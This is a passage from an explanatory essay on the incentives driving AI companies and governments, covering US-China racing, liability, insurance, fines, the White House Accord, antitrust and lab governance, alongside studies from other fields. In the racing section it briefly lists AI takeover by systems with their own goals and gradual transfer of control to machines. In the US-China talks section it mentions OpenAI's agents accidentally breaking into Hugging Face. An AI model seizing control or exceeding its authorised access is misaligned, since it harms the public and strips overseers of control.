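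Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to a decisive form of AI. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues are more worried. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), they describe Chinese scientists who seek general intelligence by other routes, including systems modelled on the brain. If they are right, counting only large language models would miss part of China's effort.

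China could also be racing for a narrower military advantage without trying to build AGI at all. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do.

China's chip purchases offer some evidence that it is planning for long-term self-sufficiency rather than a quick win in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected the next two years to decide the contest would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Bessent has an interest in showing that US export controls work, and Chinese companies may have needed fewer H200s because they could rent better chips abroad.

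The controls also make China's intentions harder to infer. If China trains fewer very large models than the United States, it may have chosen not to race, or it may lack the chips.

### The case for racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a careful account of the argument for national racing before attacking it. The argument has four assumptions:

1. A country could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
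3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI would bring cures and economic growth, so every year of delay postpones those benefits. They also argue that slowing AI would slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work. And if AI can speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

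Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with these payoffs. Each cell lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A races while B holds back, for example, A gets 4 and B gets 0. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing would make several catastrophes more likely, each by their definition about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people. They list a takeover by AI with goals of its own, a group using obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a breakdown of society after repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. Rejecting one of these dangers gives little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, an invented figure, the chance of at least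 one would be 23%. Ruling one out entirely would lower that only to 19%.

They also doubt that the winner of the race could dominate the loser. If they are right, there is less reason to race, but also less reason to fear one of the dangers they list, the use of obedient AI to seize world power, since that would require a dominant advantage. Their fear of war is less affected, because a rival might attack if it merely believed the winner would gain that advantage.

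Their other main objection is that a country can influence whether its rival races. Suppose B is 90% likely to race if A does, but only 20% likely if A visibly holds back. With the payoffs above, racing gives A an average of 2.2 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4), while holding back gives it 2.4 (0.8 × 3). Restraint is then better for A even if the racing view is right about every payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. The evidence about China therefore matters a great deal to this argument, and they favour deterrence and cooperation that would make China less likely to race.

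Rendall and colleagues add that the country that starts a race may lose it. They warn that AI could make each side unsure of the balance of power, or afraid that the other was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. They note that some analysts, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would protect those weapons even from superintelligence. But a government that didn't trust those countermeasures might strike early in a crisis.

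### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might mistake it for a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, The Straits Times reports.

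Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own.

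This agreement is hard to evaluate because neither government put it in a written statement, as VOA reports. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control decisions about using nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

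None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred term). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each side learning that the other has stopped. The incident channel can't provide that information, because each government chooses what to report.

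Common rules on testing would change companies' incentives more. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same month-long tests, neither country's companies would fall behind the other's. Chan does not expect anything as ambitious as an arms control treaty in the foreseeable future.

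### The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s

Nuclear weapons are a historical test case for predictions based on national rivalry. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. His warning was plausible because the technology was spreading and each new nuclear power gave its neighbours a reason to want a bomb too.

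By 1975, there were only about seven nuclear powers. China had tested a weapon in 1964 and India had tested a device in 1974, while Israel had almost certainly built weapons without admitting it. Kennedy had feared between 11 and 16 new nuclear powers, but there were only these three. Pakistan and North Korea built weapons later, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

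Scholars offer several explanations. Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), argued that security is only one motive for building them, and that domestic politics and international norms also matter. American protection made a bomb less necessary for allies such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections and made it more shameful to build a bomb. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), emphasised that leaders who relied on foreign trade and investment had more to lose by building one. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argued that few leaders wanted the bomb, because the decision to build one takes an unusual mixture of fear and national pride.

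If Hymans is right, the forecasters misjudged the leaders. On the other accounts, they saw one incentive correctly but missed others that offset it. Kennedy was also warning about what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed. Fear of that future helped motivate the treaty, so the forecast may have helped prevent what it predicted.

Rivalry was a much better guide to what the leading nuclear powers did. The United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, despite years of talks and several treaties. In AI, the United States and China are more like those two rivals than like Sweden, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme. AI also lacks some obstacles that slowed the spread of the bomb. A bomb earns no revenue, but AI does. Companies can also copy a finished model in hours, whereas making fuel for a bomb requires plants that inspectors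 can look for.

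## Laws, liability and company charters that change the incentives

Suppose again that a company would lose $100 million by testing a finished model for another month, and that the tests would prevent $500 million of damage on average. If it cares only about its own costs, it will wait when

*D* < *sB* + *qF*.

Here *D* is the profit the company loses by waiting, *B* is the average damage that the tests prevent, and *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears. *F* is the fine for skipping the tests, and *q* is the chance that a regulator catches the company and fines it. If *s* is 10% and there is no fine, the right-hand side comes to $50 million, so waiting would still leave the company $50 million worse off on average.

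Liability law changes *s*, while fines and audits change *F* and *q*. A rule that delays every company equally reduces *D*, because no rival can get ahead during the month. A company's charter changes none of these numbers, but it can give the decision to someone who cares less about *D*.

### Damage larger than the company

A law could in principle raise *s* to 100% by making companies pay for all the harm they cause. But victims can't collect money that a company doesn't have. If the company's assets are *A* and an accident does damage *L*, *s* can't exceed *A* / *L*, however strict the law is. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets fall short of the damage.

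Even the richest AI companies could not pay full damages for a large enough disaster. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised about $107 billion more when it listed in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If victims could claim all of this roughly $240 billion, they would recover 24% of the damage from a $1 trillion accident and 2.4% from a $10 trillion one. They might well get less, because Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and its suppliers would have claims on the same money. Investors value the company at more than $1 trillion, but much of that reflects expected future profits, which the accident might wipe out.

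Deterrence is therefore weakest for the largest harms. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much bigger the accident gets. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

### What an insurer could add

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost incentive. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only its own $10 billion, so its average loss is $10 million a year. A safety measure that halves the risk for $30 million a year would save the company only $5 million a year, so the company would not adopt it. If the company had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. The same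 measure would cut the premium by $50 million, so the company would adopt it.

The premium also makes executives pay this year for the risk of a remote disaster. But a company saves on its premium by adopting a safety measure only if the insurer can see the measure and adjust the price. Insurance can even increase harm, because a company with full cover has less to lose from an accident. Insurers counter this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover careless ones. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages.

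Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. American car insurers jointly pay for an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Other insurers have charged too little to win customers, or helped policyholders hide information that might be used against them. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for many everyday faults in their products.

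A company that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy insurance against one, so Trout thinks governments would have to require it. He proposes a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, ideally with a specialised insurer owned jointly by AI developers. The mandate would forbid developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, because no money would leave the corporate group until an accident happened. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI risks, so he isn't a neutral judge of the proposal, though his argument that companies unable to pay will underinsure doesn't depend on who makes it.

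The main practical difficulty with mandatory insurance is finding an insurer that could pay. Anthropic warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A mandate would probably need an upper limit, and damage above that limit would remain an externality. The United States, for example, requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability.

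### Fines and the chance of being caught

Regulators can fine AI developers before an accident happens. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

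Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $184 million a day, so the maximum fine equals about 18 hours of revenue. That fine would close the $50 million gap in the testing example only if the chance of being caught were at least 36%.

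The fine is this small mainly because the company has grown so fast. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter matches the third, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. A chance of just over 3% would then be enough. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost far more than a fine.

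American states have set much lower penalties. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. The law applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

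New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements are similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Fines this small won't change a frontier company's decisions, so these laws have to work mostly by showing other people what the company does. An incident report can lead to a lawsuit or lose the company a customer. But a company that must follow its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it, because a vague framework is almost impossible to violate.

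There is very little enforcement from which to estimate *q*. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since August 2026, and New York's law isn't in force yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was partly about what the framework's wording meant, as one would expect when companies write the rules they have to follow.

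A law could instead set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model of a provider and the firms that build on its AI, a minimum for either increases total safety investment. A strict minimum also lowers profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this model with an earlier one by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak rule could make products less safe. Both results depend on how the firms share costs, and Tsoy's model covers only everyday mistakes, so neither helps much in setting a minimum for catastrophic risks.

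### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
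3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* explains that it creates no legal duty. The Accord suggests that governments might later turn its terms into law.

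The Accord could raise the chance that somebody finds a fault, but it sets no fine for leaving the fault in place. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor, and none of the four promises requires it to publish the auditor's findings. The Accord also leaves *D* unchanged because, as Gan pointed out, each company can still choose its own speed.

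It may still have some indirect legal force. A company that falsely tells investors it has an independent auditor could face a claim for misleading them.

### Agreements between competitors

A company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too, but American competition law makes companies nervous about agreeing to wait. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

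In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains why a joint pause is a hard case under antitrust law. Companies that agree to stop developing a dangerous type of model are also agreeing to supply less, and restricting output is a standard example of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. He thinks most safety collaborations might well survive a legal challenge, but companies can't be sure of this in advance, and the uncertainty may be enough to deter them. He suggests this could be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025.

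OpenAI's charter has the same problem. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to consent, which could turn a unilateral promise into an illegal agreement. The charter also doesn't specify how to tell which projects are careful or close enough.

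He proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow temporary pauses in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The act protects joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. He also suggests that Congress exempt the sharing of safety information from antitrust law, as it did for information about cybersecurity threats in 2015. Without new legislation, the competition authorities could update and reissue the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, or a company could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. The amendment would do the most to make a pause possible, since the exemption and the guidelines would mainly help companies share research and test results.

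It's hard to say how much competition law is holding the companies back. Felstead doesn't cite a case in which the authorities challenged a safety agreement between AI companies, and a company that would rather not slow down has a reason to exaggerate the legal risk. Asking for a review would be a fairly easy way for an executive to show that the wish to pause is sincere. The authorities also have good reason to be suspicious, because competitors could use a safety pause to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. A law that imposed the same pause on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

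### Giving away the prize

A windfall clause is a firm's promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which reduces the reward for winning the AI race. Bova and colleagues find that many selfish firms would still sign one, because a smaller prize makes the race safer and a disaster would hurt everyone.

Take two firms in Armstrong and colleagues' race that have to decide on a pledge before either knows who is ahead. Each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), and the maximum capability *μ* is also 1. Suppose that each values a dollar given to the agreed causes as much as 60 cents of its own profit. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these results, where a safe win with no pledge is worth 1:

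| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | 49% | 0.28 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 |

Both firms do best by pledging to give everything away. The winner and the loser then end up equally well off, so neither gains by cutting corners. In this example, pledging everything is better than pledging nothing as long as each firm values a donated dollar at more than about 17 cents.

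The pledge has to bind both firms, because a firm that signs alone still loses everything if its rival wins, and so has as much reason to hurry as before. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. They also find that firms would rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead, which makes the promise more believable. But they assume that firms are free to give their profits away, and real companies have investors who paid for a share of those profits.

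OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. The non-profit would get more from a moderate success than under the cap, but much less from the very large success that people race to achieve.

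### OpenAI's board and its foundation

OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how hard it can be to use a legal power to overrule profit. The company's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that November they fired Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. The directors had legal control of the company, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

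In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, on safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee, led by Zico Kolter, can stop the company from releasing a model.

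These are strong powers, but the people who hold them aren't fully independent of the business. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowers the share price leaves the foundation with less to give away. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, OpenAI may be fixing problems before the committee has to step in, or the committee may not ask for much.

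### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this form was too weak by itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form allows directors to put the public first but does not make them accountable to the public. So Anthropic created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that earn no money but now let it elect four of the seven directors.

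The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. But it can remove the directors it elected, and a majority of directors could dismiss him. The trust has elected directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director, or of its directors overruling management to stop a release.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Anthropic's prospectus has since disclosed much of this information. The seven co-founders, acting by majority vote, control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the trust's directors. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the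 trust. The employees' votes come from another special class of share, which he says depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

So people who own a great deal of Anthropic stock have the final say, though the founders among them have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The pledge weakens their personal motive to chase profit, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

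If fewer than three founders remain in their voting group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears, International Business Times reports. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so it may not be much quicker than the founders to stop a dangerous project.

### What a share listing changes

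Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave outside shareholders very little formal power, since they can't outvote the founders or the trust. The company warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission.

But a listing makes the cost of caution much easier to see. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 5% fall after a delayed release would wipe out $55 billion in a day. Staff would see the loss in their own accounts. Most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders can't for up to a year, so the people who decide on releases have a personal interest in the share price over that period. The founders had already sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*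 (2026).

The listing also makes it easier to enforce the public purpose in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its mission. They need to hold 2% of the shares in a private company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. A charity or a concerned wealthy person could easily buy that much Anthropic stock. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because judges give directors wide discretion over the balance.

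Protection from shareholders hasn't made Anthropic willing to slow down alone. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does, which suggests that competitors influence this decision more than shareholders do. Suppliers could also influence it, since $69.8 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in purchase commitments falls due within 12 months. With roughly $240 billion in hand, Anthropic could pay that part even if it stopped training new models for a year, but it could not pay the full amount without continuing to grow.

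## What studies of other fields show about predicting from incentives

Nobody can run an experiment that gives half of the AI companies a new incentive and leaves the rest alone. Researchers in other fields have come closer to this, either by comparing similar people whose incentives happened to differ or by changing people's incentives.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used this field to test whether racing lowers quality. Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which runs the same software on each one to score its precision and its fit to the experimental data. Biologists therefore can't inflate their own scores.

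A biologist who spends longer on a protein structure improves it but risks another team publishing first. Important proteins should attract more teams, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to do worse work on more important proteins. They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts that the scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from. They then compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th).

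Among about 16,000 structures from ordinary laboratories, promising proteins had roughly a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for unpromising ones. Teams finished structures of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the bottom quarter.

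But promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this in several ways, and their estimates imply these gaps in quality between promising and unpromising proteins:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All ordinary laboratories | 0.67 |
| Allowing for the protein's size | 0.61 |
| Structures from the same lead scientist | 0.49 |
| Ordinary laboratories, beyond the gap at groups that care less about priority | 0.39 |

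The last row is the most informative. Publicly funded structural genomics groups try to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If quality is lower for promising proteins only because they are harder to solve, it should fall as much at these groups as at other laboratories. It fell by less. Hill and Stein attribute the extra fall of 0.39 at other laboratories, a little over half of the original gap, to competition. This assumes that difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally. The estimate could be too low, since the public groups may compete a little too.

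They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Those who read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were almost certainly alone. But the first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would make before submitting. Some may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners. Haste may also reduce care much less than it reduces time.

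This study covers more of the chain from incentive to outcome than most. Biologists perceived the incentive, since those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of having a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a middling one. They also responded to it in ways that lowered the quality of the field's first attempts. But later teams solved many of the same proteins again and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. This usually required a new experiment costing around $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

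The prize didn't have to be enormous to cause this. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though they got less attention than the winners. The rewards for arriving first in AI could be much larger. Racing in AI could also cause an irreversible accident, whereas another laboratory can redo a poor protein structure.

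### Reactors that changed owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that traded electricity at market prices. Some policymakers predicted that the profit incentive would lead the new owners to ignore safety, while others predicted that the same incentive would lead them to run the reactors better.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at reactors that were sold with how it changed at those that weren't. This removes the effect of nationwide trends, but it assumes that safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. After the sales, the reactors with new owners had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. These reactors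 generated more electricity too, so the improvements didn't come from running them less.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. If a hypothetical reactor made $700,000 a day after running costs, a fault that closed it for 30 days would cost its owner $21 million plus repairs. A utility whose regulator sets prices to cover its costs may bear much less of that loss. The pessimists were right that the new owners wanted profit, but they overlooked how much profit depended on avoiding faults.

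The improvement may be small. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant, and it depended on including 2008 and 2009. The evidence that the predicted harm didn't appear is therefore stronger than the evidence that profit made reactors safer.

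The study also doesn't show that the chance of a meltdown fell. Meltdowns are too rare to measure that chance directly, so Hausman had to assume that smaller incidents are correlated with the risk of a large one. She also warns that owners have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe because the law limits their liability, and that her result probably depends on a strict regulator who can close an unsafe plant. An owner who expected to shut a reactor soon anyway might skip repairs.

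An AI company has a similar reason to prevent everyday faults if they drive customers away. But American AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which makes an unsafe plant unprofitable by closing it before anything goes wrong. The reactors' owners earned money by keeping an existing machine running, whereas an AI company's future profit may depend on finishing the next model before a rival does.

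### Airline profits and accidents

If a company takes care because it has future profits to protect, a company with poor prospects should take less care. Airlines provide some evidence for this. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. An airline short of money may save on maintenance or training. But poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation is weaker evidence about incentives than evidence from a change of ownership or an experiment.

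BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One interpretation is that managers close to a target have the most to gain from a small saving. Madsen doubts that they consciously trade safety for the target, which fits Munger's view that incentives can bias people without their noticing.

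Rose and Madsen could both be right, because Rose looked at how profitable an airline was and Madsen looked at how far it was from its own goal. But someone who knew only that an airline's profits had collapsed wouldn't know whether to expect more accidents or fewer. The same problem arises for a frontier company that misses its revenue forecast. Its executives might cut safety work to reach the target, or they might be so far from it that doing so wouldn't help.

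### Fines for late parents

Incentives sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents eventually rose to about twice its earlier level, and it didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

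One explanation is that the fine replaced guilt. Suppose that guilt makes being late feel as bad as losing *g* shekels, and that a fine of *f* removes a share *c* of the guilt. Being late then costs *f* + (1 − *c*)*g* instead of *g*, so the fine makes lateness cheaper whenever

*f* < *cg*.

If guilt is worth 20 shekels and the fine removes three-quarters of it, a fine of 10 lowers the cost of being late from 20 shekels to 15, while a fine of 30 raises it to 35. Even if this explanation is right, then, a large enough fine should reduce lateness. This is consistent with Munger's price-fixers, who carried on under modest fines and mostly stopped after executives went to prison.

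Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine showed parents what the centre would do to someone who kept coming late, which they hadn't known before. They learned that the consequences were mild, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed. A small penalty for AI companies could have the same effect if it showed them that a regulator they had feared would do very little. The guilt explanation is harder to apply, because a company doesn't have to face a teacher it has kept waiting, though its staff may still feel responsible for what it does.

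The experiment tested only one size of fine at a few centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) explained in their follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, that they originally had only weekly averages for each centre, which can't show whether more families were coming late or the same families were coming late more often. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues used online survey experiments to test how robust the finding was. Surveys make it easier to vary one detail at a time, but people who imagine collecting a child may not behave like parents stuck at work.

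The study shows that a penalty can backfire, but it doesn't show how often this happens. People remember and repeat the result because it is surprising, so its fame is little evidence that it is typical. The study is a problem for the claim that incentives predict outcomes because a forecaster who knew the exact size of the fine could still have predicted the wrong direction of change, since the fine weakened an incentive that nobody had written down.

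### Testing the forecasters

Explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment. Participants in the experiment pressed the A and B keys alternately, as many times as they could in ten minutes. Some treatments offered money for more presses. Others appealed to altruism, offered a gift or used people's dislike of losing something.

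*What Motivates Effort?* (2018), a companion paper by DellaVigna and Pope, describes the behaviour itself. People who earned nothing extra for pressing faster scored about 1,500 points on average. A bonus of one cent per 100 points raised this to about 2,000, while ten cents raised it only to about 2,200. Knowing that a bonus existed was therefore more useful for predicting scores than knowing its size. Even a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points raised scores to about 1,900, although the day-care result might have led someone to expect such a tiny payment to backfire.

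The experts' average forecast was close to the measured results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If 25 forecasters are each typically wrong by 200 points, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by only about 40. But averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share, so if a hundred critics of AI all reason from the same slogan, their average forecast may be little more accurate than one critic's.

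Professors with higher rank or more citations were no more accurate than their colleagues. As a group, the experts came closer to the measured effects than students and other non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from least to most effective. This is a serious weakness for policy, because a government choosing between a fine and an audit mainly needs to know which works better. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Pope used measures of effort, confidence and ability to identify a group of non-experts who forecast better than the experts. These results surprised the forecasters.

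The study supports the weak version of the incentive claim under nearly ideal conditions. Forecasters knew exactly what each participant stood to gain, and they saw the results of three treatments before predicting the rest. Each participant worked alone on a simple task. The study tests whether people perceive an incentive and respond to it, but not what happens when rivals react to one another or a law restricts them. Kennedy had to account for both when he warned about the spread of nuclear weapons.

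### Selection without intention

Incentives can also predict an outcome when nobody responds to them. Economists often assume that companies maximise profit, and critics object that managers don't know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that economists don't need this assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining travellers will be a day later, although none of them planned their route. In the same way, an economist may be able to predict which kinds of company will survive without knowing what any manager wants. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, describe this argument as one in which markets "adopt" the companies that suit them.

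But selection produces reliable predictions only when there are many companies, when they get quick feedback and when the unsuitable ones fail.

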